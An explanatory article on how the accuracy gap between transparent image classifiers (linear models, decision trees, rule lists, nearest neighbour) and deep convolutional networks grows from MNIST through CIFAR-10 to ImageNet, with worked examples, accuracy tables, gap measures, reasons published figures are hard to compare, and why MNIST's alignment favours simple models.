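# How the accuracy gap between transparent and deep image classifiers grows from MNIST to ImageNet

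## What is a transparent image classifier, and which datasets is it tested on?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "7" or "truck". It receives the image as raw pixels, which are numbers that give the brightness or colour at each point. Developers train a classifier on images whose labels they know, then measure its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly in a test set not used for training. For more than a decade the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file can inspect these weights, but hardly anyone could use them to explain why the network labelled a particular photograph "truck".

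A transparent classifier is a model simple enough that a person can write down and inspect its whole computation from pixels to label. A deep network is also arithmetic, so the difference is partly one of degree. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes meanings of transparency that people often conflate. In the strictest, a person could work through every calculation from the input and the model in a reasonable time. In a looser one, each input, weight and step has its own intuitive explanation. Linear models, decision trees, rule lists and nearest neighbour all have a simple form, but whether a given one meets either definition depends on its size.

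A transparent classifier's simple form makes it less accurate than a deep network. The accuracy gap is the test accuracy of a deep network (the reference network) minus that of the transparent classifier on the same dataset, in percentage points. The gap is small on neat handwritten digits and large on photographs.

### Four kinds of transparent classifier

A linear classifier has one weight per pixel for each class. For each class, it multiplies every pixel by its weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant, then picks the class with the highest total. Because each weight belongs to one pixel, a person can display a class's weights as an image, bright where ink counts towards the class and dark where ink counts against it.

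Training affects how readable that weight image is. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two such classifiers on 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, with 784 weights for each of the ten classes. One used the usual training objective, and the other used an objective based on the straight-line distance between the image and each class's weights. (The second model is also linear, because the weight image *w* nearest to an image *x* is the one with the highest value of *w·x* − |*w*|²/2, a weighted sum plus a constant.) The two models' accuracies were within 0.01 percentage points of each other. But the distance-based weights resembled pictures of the digits, with almost nothing at the margins, while the usual training left stray weights across the empty border.

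A decision tree compares one pixel with a threshold, branches left or right on the result, and repeats this with other pixels until it reaches an end point that carries a label. A person can inspect the path to that label, for example that pixel 350 was darker than 100 and pixel 210 was brighter than 40, so the image is a "7". *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) includes some trees limited to a depth of ten. Such a tree labels any image after at most ten comparisons, so a single decision can be easy to follow, but the whole tree can have as many as 1,024 end points, which is too many for anyone to take in at once.

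Keeping a tree small costs training accuracy, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes the trade as a single quantity to minimise:

fraction of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model

If size is the number of end points and λ is 0.01, adding an end point is worthwhile only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

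A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the prediction. Rudin's example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors, and otherwise no arrest. These rules are the entire model, which can be this short because age and prior offences mean something on their own, unlike a single pixel. Rudin writes of images that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense".

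Rules over pixels get long, as *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks* (Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk, 2025) shows for handwritten digits. Each rule, or "hyperblock", gives a minimum and a maximum for each pixel in a set, and an image satisfies the rule if all those pixels fall inside their ranges. The rules have no order, and those that match an image vote on its label. After simplification, the model for all ten digits had 2,534 blocks containing 1.43 million pixel ranges, or roughly 560 ranges per rule. The blocks covered only 70% of the test images, and a form of nearest neighbour labelled the rest. To tell 2s from 7s, the same method needed on average 44 blocks and 749 ranges, though the smaller task also allowed more thorough simplification. Snyder and colleagues call the model fully explainable because a person can trace any one decision through it, which is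 true, but the model is far longer than a three-line rule list.

Nearest neighbour needs almost no training. It stores every training image and measures the distance from a new image to each of them, typically as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. It then copies the label of the closest one or takes a vote among the closest few. A person can look at the stored example and judge whether it resembles the new image. Snyder and colleagues object that reducing hundreds of pixel differences to one number hides which pixels mattered. Their own fallback counts how many pixels agree within a tolerance.

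### A four-pixel example

Suppose a classifier sorts two-by-two images into two classes, upright stroke and flat stroke. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In one image, the top row is 0.9 and 0.2, and the bottom row is 0.8 and 0.1. The left column is bright, so this is an upright stroke.

Suppose the weights for "upright" are 1, −1, 1, −1 and the weights for "flat" are 1, 1, −1, −1. The scores are:

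- upright: 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.4
- flat: 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.2

The classifier correctly picks "upright". Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives 0, −2, 2, 0, so the decision depends only on whether the bottom-left pixel is brighter than the top-right one. The top-left pixel has a weight of 1 in both classes, so it has no effect on the decision. Even with only four pixels, someone who read only the "upright" weights would wrongly conclude that the top-left pixel matters.

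If the stroke moves one column to the right, the pixels become 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. "Upright" then scores −1.4 and "flat" scores 0.2, so the classifier is wrong. Better weights can't fix this. Adding the two perfect upright strokes together, pixel by pixel, gives 1 at every pixel, and so does adding the two perfect flat strokes. The two upright images therefore have the same combined score as the two flat ones under any weights, and no threshold can have both uprights above it and both flats below. The two sets are not linearly separable, which means that no single weighted sum of pixels with a threshold can divide them without error.

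A convolutional network, the standard kind of deep network for images, avoids this problem by applying the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. For example, a filter one pixel wide and two tall, with both weights equal to 1, gives 1.7 for the left column of the first image and 0.3 for the right. On the shifted image it gives 0.3 and 1.7. A step called pooling then keeps only the larger value, which is 1.7 for both images. A flat stroke with pixels 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 1.1, so a threshold of 1.5 now separates the two kinds of stroke wherever they lie.

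Real networks do this on a larger scale. Each layer has many filters, whose weights are learned in training, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) describes the classical design, which alternates layers of convolution and pooling. Later filters work on the feature maps of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of strokes or edges instead of single pixels. This matters more than the number of weights. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), a convolutional network with 1.4 million weights beat a network with 1.7 million weights and no convolution by more than 20 percentage points when both were trained on small colour photographs. The two designs also differ in other details, but none that would obviously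 explain so wide a margin.

### The datasets

The standard test datasets range from small greyscale images of digits to large colour photographs. The "values per image" column gives the number of raw pixel values a transparent classifier receives; a colour image has three values per pixel.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training / test images | Size in pixels | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
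| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28×28, grey | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothes, shoes and bags | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28×28, grey | 784 |
| SVHN | house-number digits in street photographs | 10 | 73,257 / 26,032 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of animals, plants, people, objects and scenes | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 |
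| Tiny ImageNet | reduced photographs from ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 64×64, colour | 12,288 |
| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | over 1.2 million / 50,000 (validation set) | varies; usually cropped to 224×224, colour | 150,528 |

MNIST's digits come from a handwriting collection at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced them to their writers, who were Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Each digit is scaled to a common size and centred. Xiao and colleagues built Fashion-MNIST at the online retailer Zalando as a harder replacement in the same format. They used one front-view photograph of each product, trimmed away the plain background, and left out white products because they hardly showed against it.

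SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has the same ten classes as MNIST, but its images are much messier. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues cut the digits out of Google Street View photographs, so fonts, colours and lighting vary. The original digits range from 9 to 403 pixels in height. According to Stanford's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, the cropping leaves parts of neighbouring digits at the sides of many images. Another 531,131 easier digits are available for training, so it's worth checking whether a reported result used them.

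The CIFAR datasets contain images of objects instead of digits. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 don't overlap. Krizhevsky specifies in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickups. CIFAR-100 has classes as different as whales and wardrobes.

The version of ImageNet that nearly everyone uses is the set of photographs for an annual contest that began in 2010, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images (*A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, 2017). Unlike in CIFAR images, the object may be small, partly hidden or cut off by the frame. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) illustrates this difference with pictures of tennis balls.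 Tiny ImageNet keeps 200 of the classes, with 500 training images each (Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*).

Some pairs of these datasets make cleaner comparisons because they differ in fewer ways. Fashion-MNIST shows different things from MNIST but has the same image size, number of classes and number of training images. CIFAR-100 has more classes than CIFAR-10 and also fewer training images per class, 500 instead of 5,000. MNIST and ImageNet differ in practically all of these ways.

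The last column of the table also bears on how transparent these classifiers are. A linear classifier on ImageNet crops needs 150,528 weights for each of 1,000 classes, or about 150 million in all. VGG16, a well-known deep network for the same task, has 138.4 million by Snyder and colleagues' count. Lipton argued in KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) that a linear model with thousands or millions of inputs may be no easier to understand than a neural network, and that a very large decision tree has the same problem. In images, a single pixel also means little, because the same stroke lands on different pixels in different images of the same digit. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) compared which pixels mattered most to a decision tree, a combination of many trees and a convolutional network on MNIST, and found no agreement among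 them.

### Why the gap matters

Some researchers argue that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, which would leave little reason to use opaque models for important decisions. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability requires giving up accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning (2019)* goes further, claiming that one can "pretty much always find an accurate-yet-interpretable model", even where the alternative is a deep network.

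Demonstrations of interpretable image models often use easy data. Snyder and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can scale to large, high-dimensional datasets with competitive accuracy, but their image evidence is MNIST, where their model makes about 24 times as many errors as the best convolutional network they cite. Baek and colleagues also use MNIST for their image experiment, which they describe as a proof of concept. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds Fashion-MNIST, which is harder but has the same format of small, centred, grey images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes MNIST as widely considered too easy for current research. A high MNIST score doesn't show whether a model will also do well on photographs.

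Rudin makes her claim mainly for structured data, such as tables whose columns are each meaningful, and grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. For images, she proposes a deep network with an extra layer at the end that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a blue jay. She reports that these networks are nearly as accurate as the ones they are derived from. But the deep network still processes the pixels before the comparison, so this result is not evidence about classifiers that work on raw pixels.

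## How large is the accuracy gap on each dataset?

A linear classifier trails the best networks by about 7 percentage points on MNIST and 13 on Fashion-MNIST. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it trails a good network by 56 points. A search found no published accuracy for a linear classifier, a single tree or nearest neighbour on the raw pixels of SVHN, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet or full ImageNet. Such results may be in an appendix, but for now readers have to estimate the gap on those datasets from related experiments.

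### The accuracy table

The best side-by-side figures come from Xiao and colleagues, who ran the same simple classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and averaged five runs of each. Their most accurate linear model on MNIST scored 92.9% there and 83.9% on Fashion-MNIST. It is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to separate classes by a wide margin. It has one linear boundary for each pair of classes, 45 in all, and the boundaries vote on the label. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, scored about 91% on MNIST in the same benchmark, while Greydanus (2020) got 94% with it in *Scaling down Deep Learning*. The SVM's 92.9% falls between these two results and is a fair figure for linear models on MNIST.

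In *CIFAR-10*, Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues (2016) tested logistic regression, nearest neighbour and a convolutional network on the dataset of that name. *Deep Forest* (2017) reports 37.3% for logistic regression, close to their 37.5%. The trees for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024), and the MNIST tree comes from Xiao and colleagues. The MNIST tree is not small, since it can be up to 50 comparisons deep, but limiting it to ten lowers its accuracy by only 1.3 points.

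*Deep Trees* also lists the best network results known in October 2024: 99.87% on MNIST, 96.91% on Fashion-MNIST and 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network was pretrained, meaning it was first trained on other images. The paper mentions no outside images for the other two.

The remaining reference networks are older. *Network In Network* (2013) reached an error of 2.35% on SVHN, counting the extra easy digits as part of the dataset. *Learning Discriminative Features Via Weights-biased Softmax Loss* (2019) reached an accuracy of 71.38% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure is only a lower bound for deep networks, since later ones do far better. *Cross Pixel Optical Flow Similarity for Self-Supervised Learning* (2018) lists it for a linear classifier on the fifth layer of AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet contest winner.

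Test accuracy in per cent (a dash means that the search found no figure):

| Dataset | Linear | Single tree | Nearest neighbour | Network trained on this dataset alone | Network with outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9 | 88.6 | about 95 | 99.87 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.9 | 80.0 | 85.4 | 96.91 | – |
| SVHN | – | – | – | 97.65 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.5 | 30.5 | 33.9 | 93.33 | 99.5 |
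| CIFAR-100 | – | – | – | 71.38 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | – | – | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | – | – | – | at least 50.5 | – |

The gap widens by 48.9 points from MNIST to CIFAR-10 because the linear classifier's accuracy falls by 55.4 points, while the network's falls by only 6.5.

The same pattern appears within a single paper, so it isn't an accident of mixing sources. *Deep Trees* applied one ordinary tree method to all three datasets and got 86.0% on digits, 80.0% on clothes and 30.5% on small colour photographs. Accuracy fell by 6 points from digits to clothes and by almost 50 from clothes to photographs.

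### What is the gap on ImageNet likely to be?

The nearest thing to a raw-pixel result on photographs with many classes predates the deep learning era. *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) trained a linear SVM on the grey values of the pixels in Caltech-101, a set of 9,144 photographs in 101 object categories plus one of backgrounds. The SVM scored 16.1% with 15 training images per class and 17.3% with 30. Random guessing scores under 1%, and the better recognition systems of the day scored above 60%.

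The 17.3% figure for Caltech-101 is not a reliable forecast for ImageNet. ImageNet has about ten times as many classes, which should make the task harder, but also about 40 times as many training images per class, which should help. In Caltech-101, the background also often correlates with the category, so a pixel classifier can label some images correctly without recognising the object.

The test behind the AlexNet figure gives better evidence on ImageNet itself. Researchers freeze a network, take the outputs of one layer, shrink them to between 9,000 and 10,000 values per image, and train a linear classifier on those values. *Cross Pixel Optical Flow Similarity for Self-Supervised Learning* lists an accuracy of 11.6% on the validation images for a linear classifier on the first layer of an untrained network with random weights. Rescaling the random weights raised that to 17.5%, and even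 a first layer trained on ImageNet's labels gave only 19.3%.

None of these inputs are raw pixels. The first layer sets every negative filter response to zero, which lets the classifier on top use patterns that no weighted sum of pixels can express, but the shrinking removes detail that a raw-pixel classifier would keep. On balance, a linear classifier on ImageNet's raw pixels would probably score below 20%, and quite possibly well below.

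A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026) fed raw pixels to TabPFN v3, a neural network pretrained to fill in missing cells in tables. TabPFN is not transparent, but like a linear classifier, it treats the pixels as separate columns, with no information about which ones are neighbours.

TabPFN has no built-in knowledge of spatial layout, but this hardly mattered on MNIST. Given 2,000 examples of each digit, it scored 98.6%, slightly below a simple convolutional network and above a large collection of decision trees. On 100 of Tiny ImageNet's classes, with 100 examples of each, it scored 11.2%. The default settings left about half of the pixels unused, but compressing each image to use all of it raised accuracy by only about two points. The researchers attribute the low score to the missing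 knowledge of spatial layout. That is plausible, though 100 images per class is not many and accuracy was still rising when the experiment stopped.

Older methods also do badly on ImageNet when they use hand-designed features. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compared many ImageNet models, including some based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image regions. The Fisher vector models scored so far below the convolutional networks that the paper leaves them out of its main plots so that readers can tell the networks apart. Since models using features that experts designed for photographs do this badly, models using raw pixels are unlikely to do well.

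### Three ways to measure the gap

Write *A* for accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, with *A*ₜ for the transparent classifier and *A*ₙ for the reference network, and let *k* be the number of classes. Then:

- gap in points = 100 × (*A*ₙ − *A*ₜ)
- error ratio = (1 − *A*ₜ) / (1 − *A*ₙ)
- chance-corrected accuracy = (*A* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

The third formula treats a classifier as if it labelled a share *p* of the images correctly and guessed at random among the *k* classes on the rest. Its accuracy would then be *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, and solving for *p* gives the formula. A linear classifier with 37.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 does as well as one that labels 30.6% of the images correctly and guesses on the other 69.4%, getting a tenth of those right.

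The measures below cover the three complete rows of the accuracy table and use the network trained on each dataset alone as the reference.

| Dataset | Classifier | Gap in points | Error ratio | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | linear | 7.0 | 55 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | tree | 11.3 | 88 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | nearest neighbour | about 5 | about 35 | about 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | linear | 13.0 | 5.2 | 0.82 |
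| Fashion-MNIST | tree | 16.9 | 6.5 | 0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST | nearest neighbour | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | linear | 55.8 | 9.4 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | tree | 62.9 | 10.4 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | nearest neighbour | 59.5 | 9.9 | 0.27 |

The reference networks' own chance-corrected accuracies are above 0.99 on MNIST, 0.97 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

The gap in percentage points grows steadily from MNIST to CIFAR-10, but the ratio between error rates is largest on MNIST of the three datasets, for every kind of classifier. The linear classifier makes 710 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images and the best network makes 13. The linear classifier is therefore only 7 points behind, but it makes about 55 times as many mistakes.

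When the network is nearly perfect, though, a few more or fewer mistakes change the error ratio a lot. If the MNIST network had by chance made 17 mistakes instead of 13, the ratio would be 42, and with 9 mistakes it would be 79. Against a network with 99% accuracy, the ratio would be 7. The gap in percentage points would change by less than one point across all these cases.

A classifier can't be wrong on more than 100% of the images, so the error ratio can't exceed 1 / (1 − *A*ₙ). The gap and the ratio are therefore likely to diverge again between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Suppose a network trained on ImageNet alone gets 80% right, a round figure for a good modern one, and a linear classifier on raw pixels gets between 0% and 20%. The gap is then between 60 and 80 points, larger than CIFAR-10's 56, but the error ratio is between 4 and 5, about half of CIFAR-10's 9.4. The network's 20% error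 limits the ratio to 5, whatever the linear classifier's exact accuracy.

The accuracy gap and the error ratio also move in opposite directions on real data from a very different setting. *Evaluating Hierarchy-Aware Deep Learning for the Recognition of Tironian Notes* (2026), a study of an old Latin shorthand, compares nearest neighbour on black-and-white pixels with nearest neighbour on the features of a trained deep network, ResNet18. The scores are 90.1% and 98.5% on an easy set of handwritten signs, and 4.2% and 25.2% on a hard set called Vergilius Turonensis. The gap rises from 8.4 points to 21.0, while the error ratio drops from 6.7 to 1.3. Both versions are wrong most of the time on the hard set, so the error ratio there has to be below 2.

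Correcting for chance matters when datasets have different numbers of classes. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 all have ten, so the correction multiplies each gap by 10/9 and doesn't change their order. After correction, the 17.3% accuracy on Caltech-101 becomes 0.16, about half the 0.31 for CIFAR-10, where the raw accuracy is 37.5%. This is a more sensible comparison than dividing accuracy by chance, which makes the Caltech-101 classifier look far better because its accuracy is nearly 18 times chance, while CIFAR-10's is less than four times. But the correction removes only the benefit of lucky guesses. It doesn't account for a longer list of labels containing more classes that look alike.

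A compromise between points and ratios is to stretch the accuracy scale near both ends, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The probit scale does this by converting each accuracy into a position on the bell curve. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* uses this scale and finds that it describes the relationship between networks' scores on the original and new test sets better than plain percentages do. On the probit scale, the linear classifier's gap is again largest on CIFAR-10, at 1.8, with MNIST close behind at 1.5 and Fashion-MNIST at 0.9.

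Percentage points are the most useful measure of what someone gives up by choosing a transparent classifier, because they count the extra mistakes per hundred images. They also depend least on which excellent network is used as the reference. The error ratio is still useful because a small gap in points on MNIST doesn't mean the two models are nearly equal.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

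Each number in the accuracy table depends on choices that have little to do with the dataset.

**Tuning** can matter more than the choice of model. Xiao and colleagues trained one type of linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST with various training objectives and penalties on large weights. Every version used weighted sums of the same pixels, yet accuracy ranged from 48.4% to 83.6%, because training with the weakest settings failed to find good weights. Something similar probably explains why *Deep Forest* reports 16.3% on CIFAR-10 for a linear SVM and 37.3% for logistic regression. Both models are linear and were tested on the same dataset, so the dataset can't explain the 21-point difference. A reader who saw only the SVM result would badly overestimate the gap between transparent and deep classifiers.

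Abouelnaga and colleagues list an "SVM" with 49.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10's raw pixels. The label could be mistaken for a linear model, but this one is almost certainly not linear, since 49.9% would be remarkably high for a linear model on raw pixels. They don't give the kernel, the setting that determines whether the boundaries are straight or curved, and the software library they used defaults to curved ones.

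**Pre-processing** also changes the simple models' scores. Abouelnaga and colleagues tried principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the 3,072 pixel values with a smaller number of weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between images as possible. With 200 of these sums, logistic regression rose from 37.5% to 41.0%. The improved model is still a linear classifier on raw pixels, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The original model had overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental features of the training images. With the higher score, the CIFAR-10 gap is 52 points instead of 56.

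Nearest neighbour's accuracy rose even more, from 33.9% to 41.8%, with only 30 sums. That puts it slightly ahead of logistic regression, so the ranking of the simple classifiers on CIFAR-10 depends on this step.

**Augmentation** usually helps only the network. Abouelnaga and colleagues enlarged the network's training set with cropped, mirrored and rescaled copies of the images, evened out contrast, and removed correlations between pixels. They report none of these steps for the simple classifiers, so an unknown part of the 56-point gap comes from the training procedure rather than the kind of model.

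**The design of the tree** makes a large difference on MNIST. *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (2019) tested five methods for growing trees that check one pixel at a time. Four scored between 88.0% and 88.5%, and the fifth scored 78.5%. Trees that check a weighted sum of many pixels at each branch do better. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) cites one with 75 nodes and an error of 5.7%, and another with 33 nodes and an error of about 10%. The 75-node tree halves the single tree's gap on MNIST, from 11.3 points to 5.6. A person can still display each of its branches as an image, but following a decision requires checking a whole image of weights at every branch instead of one pixel.

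**Training set size** can reverse the comparison. *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* (2021) compared several convolutional networks with a random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, after training them on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 10,000 images. The forest was more accurate when there were few images. A forest is too large to count as transparent, but it works on raw pixels and isn't designed to use their layout. Its lead on small subsets shows that the networks' advantage depends on having enough data, so an accuracy gap measured with 50,000 training images doesn't carry over to a training set of 500.

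Pretraining has the largest effect on the error ratio. Replacing the CIFAR-10 reference network with the pretrained one widens the linear classifier's gap only from 56 to 62 points, but raises its error ratio from 9.4 to 125. Choosing a different reference network trained without outside data also changes the ratio. Abouelnaga and colleagues cite one with 96.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would put the ratio at 18.

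Accuracies listed under "simple" methods can also depend on a deep network that isn't mentioned. *Integrating kNN with Foundation Models for Adaptable and Privacy-Aware Image Classification* (2024) reports nearest-neighbour accuracies of 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and 63.6% on CIFAR-100, but the distances are between features from ResNet-101, a deep network. The rule for picking the label is about as simple as it is with raw pixels, and the extra 53 points on CIFAR-10 come almost entirely from the network's features.

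Results reported under the same dataset name don't always come from the same test. *Connectivity-Optimized Representation Learning via Persistent Homology* (2019) uses CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad ones for some comparisons, and shrinks Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet photographs to 32×32 pixels. Shrinking alone typically lowers the accuracy of standard ImageNet models by 5% to 10%, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021). Researchers don't have Tiny ImageNet's official test labels, so most results are on its validation images.

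Even with the right images and all 100 classes, the reference accuracy for CIFAR-100 is uncertain. *Network In Network* got 64.3% on CIFAR-100 using settings from CIFAR-10 without retuning them, 7 points below the 71.4% in the table. The gap calculated for any future raw-pixel result on CIFAR-100 will be uncertain for the same reason.

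## Why do simple models do so well on MNIST?

A weighted sum of pixels works only when a given pixel means much the same thing in every image. In the two-by-two example, moving a stroke by one pixel broke the classifier. MNIST's creators cut out each digit, scaled it, centred it and put it on an empty background, so the digits hardly move from one image to the next. This preparation removes much of the variation that a linear classifier or a decision tree would otherwise have to handle.

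### From NIST's scans to MNIST

The MNIST digits come from a large collection of handwriting. Grother's *NIST Special Database 19. NIST Handprinted Forms and Characters Database* lists 810,000 images of single characters, taken from forms filled in by 3,600 people. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun had turned part of this material into MNIST by 1994. They described the image processing only briefly, and the exact procedure was lost for about 25 years.

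Yadav and Bottou reconstructed it. They wrote a version of the procedure, matched its output to the real MNIST digits one by one, and adjusted it until the two nearly coincided. In their final version, 147 of the 60,000 training digits sit one pixel away from the originals. Apart from those shifts, no pixel differs by more than 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The steps are therefore known quite precisely:

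1. NIST's images show one digit each at 128×128 pixels, in pure black and white. This removes the rest of the form, along with differences in ink, paper and lighting.
2. A program crops the image to the digit and shrinks it to fit a box of 20×20 pixels, keeping its proportions. Large and small handwriting come out the same size. The shrinking also creates the grey edges, since a pixel that lies half on a stroke gets a middling value.
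3. The program finds the digit's centre of mass, which is the average position of its ink, and puts that point in the middle of a 28×28 frame. This removes differences in position.
4. The rest of the frame stays at zero. The box covers 400 of the frame's 784 pixels, so at least 384 pixels are blank in every image, and no background can distract the classifier.

After these steps, the digits still differ in slant, stroke thickness and personal style. Some people put a bar through a 7, for example, or a flag on top of a 1.

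The choice of writers also made the task easier. NIST had intended the Census Bureau employees' digits for training and the high-school students' digits, which are harder to read, for testing. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups in both sets, so the test digits resemble the training digits. Yadav and Bottou found that 48 employees wrote 4,999 of the 10,000 test digits. They describe these digits as very clean and say the digits add little to the total test error.

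A small rounding error in step 3 shows how much accuracy depends on alignment. It leaves the average digit's centre of mass half a pixel from the centre of the frame, which is only a fortieth of the width of the box. This does no harm as long as the training and test digits share the offset. But when Yadav and Bottou trained on correctly centred digits, performance on the standard test set became substantially worse, though they don't report by how much.

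Another way to check the alignment is to average all the training images of each digit. If the digits didn't line up, the ten averages would be similar smudges. In *Non-neural MNIST benchmarks*, a hobbyist made these averages in 2015, adjusted them so that digits with more ink had no advantage, and gave each test image the label of the average it overlapped with most. 82.4% of the labels were correct. The method is a linear classifier whose weights are the average images, with no tuning to tell one digit from another. Training the weights to do that raises accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

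The same hobbyist then used PCA to find the 30 main ways in which the images of each digit vary. Labeling each test image as the digit whose 30 patterns could rebuild it most closely raised accuracy to 94.6%. Once handwritten 4s are the same size and in the same place, for example, a few dozen patterns capture most of the differences that matter.

### Straightening the digits

If alignment makes the simple models accurate, further alignment should make them more accurate. MNIST's creators tried this in the 1990s by removing the digits' slant. Their program measured how far each digit leaned and shifted its rows of pixels sideways until its long axis was vertical. They then trained the same kinds of classifier on the standard and the straightened digits.

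| Classifier | Test error, standard digits | Test error, straightened digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.0% | 8.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Small network without convolution (300 hidden units) | 4.7% | 1.6% |

Straightening the digits removed 30% of the linear classifier's mistakes and just over half of nearest neighbour's. It also removed two thirds of the small network's mistakes, so the benefit isn't limited to transparent models. A convolutional network of the time had an error rate of 0.95% on the standard digits. Straightening reduces the gap between nearest neighbour and that network from about 4 percentage points to about 1.5, although it might have helped the convolutional network a little too.

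This is close to a controlled experiment, but the straightened images were also cropped to 20×20 pixels, and framing can also affect accuracy. LeCun notes in *MNIST handwritten digit database* that SVMs and nearest neighbour make fewer errors when the digits are centred by the smallest rectangle around them instead of by centre of mass. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the cropping.

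The 12% error is also high by later standards. In the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, logistic regression has an 8.3% error on the standard digits, about the same as the older linear classifier has on straightened digits. The figures in the table are best compared with each other rather than with later results.

### How much one pixel reveals

With digits this well aligned, even a single pixel carries a lot of information. The data scientist David Robinson made this point in a short script, *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (dgrtwo, 2017). For each pixel and each pair of digits from 0 to 4, the script estimates how often a random image of one digit has more ink at that point than a random image of the other. It uses one in 20 of the images and charts the results, but doesn't give any accuracies.

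Three months later, Xiao and colleagues cited Robinson's analysis when they launched Fashion-MNIST. Their first reason for replacing MNIST was that it is too easy. Their evidence included the claim that one pixel can tell most pairs of digits apart "pretty well".

*Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021), a blog post, later reported how accurately one pixel can tell two digits apart. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, the blogger trained a logistic regression on every pixel separately, kept the pixel that did best on the training images, and tried it on the test images. Guessing would get about 50% right. The best pixel got 99% for 0 and 1, the easiest pair, and 76% for 3 and 5, the hardest. It reached 90% for 15 of the 45 pairs and 95% for only three (0 and 1, 0 and 4, 1 and 8). Whether one pixel can distinguish "most pairs" "pretty well" therefore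 depends on the accuracy required. At 90%, it can do so for only a third of them.

Robinson's later post on Variance Explained, *Exploring handwritten digit classification*, shows where digits differ. A 1 nearly always has ink at the centre of the frame and a 0 hardly ever does, so one pixel there is almost enough to tell them apart. A 4 and a 9 differ mainly in a small region at the top, where a 9 closes its loop. These clues would be useless if the digits' positions in the frame varied, because the centre of the frame would no longer be the centre of the 0.

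Decision trees, which check one pixel at a time, also do well on MNIST because the digits are aligned, so each check provides some information about the label. In Xiao and colleagues' benchmark, a tree reached 87.3% accuracy with ten checks per image.

### Can a linear boundary separate the digits?

A linear classifier uses all 784 pixels, so it can do much better than a classifier that uses only one. For years it was unclear whether a linear classifier could separate the digits perfectly, and published sources contradict each other. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2025) settled the question by testing every pair of digits.

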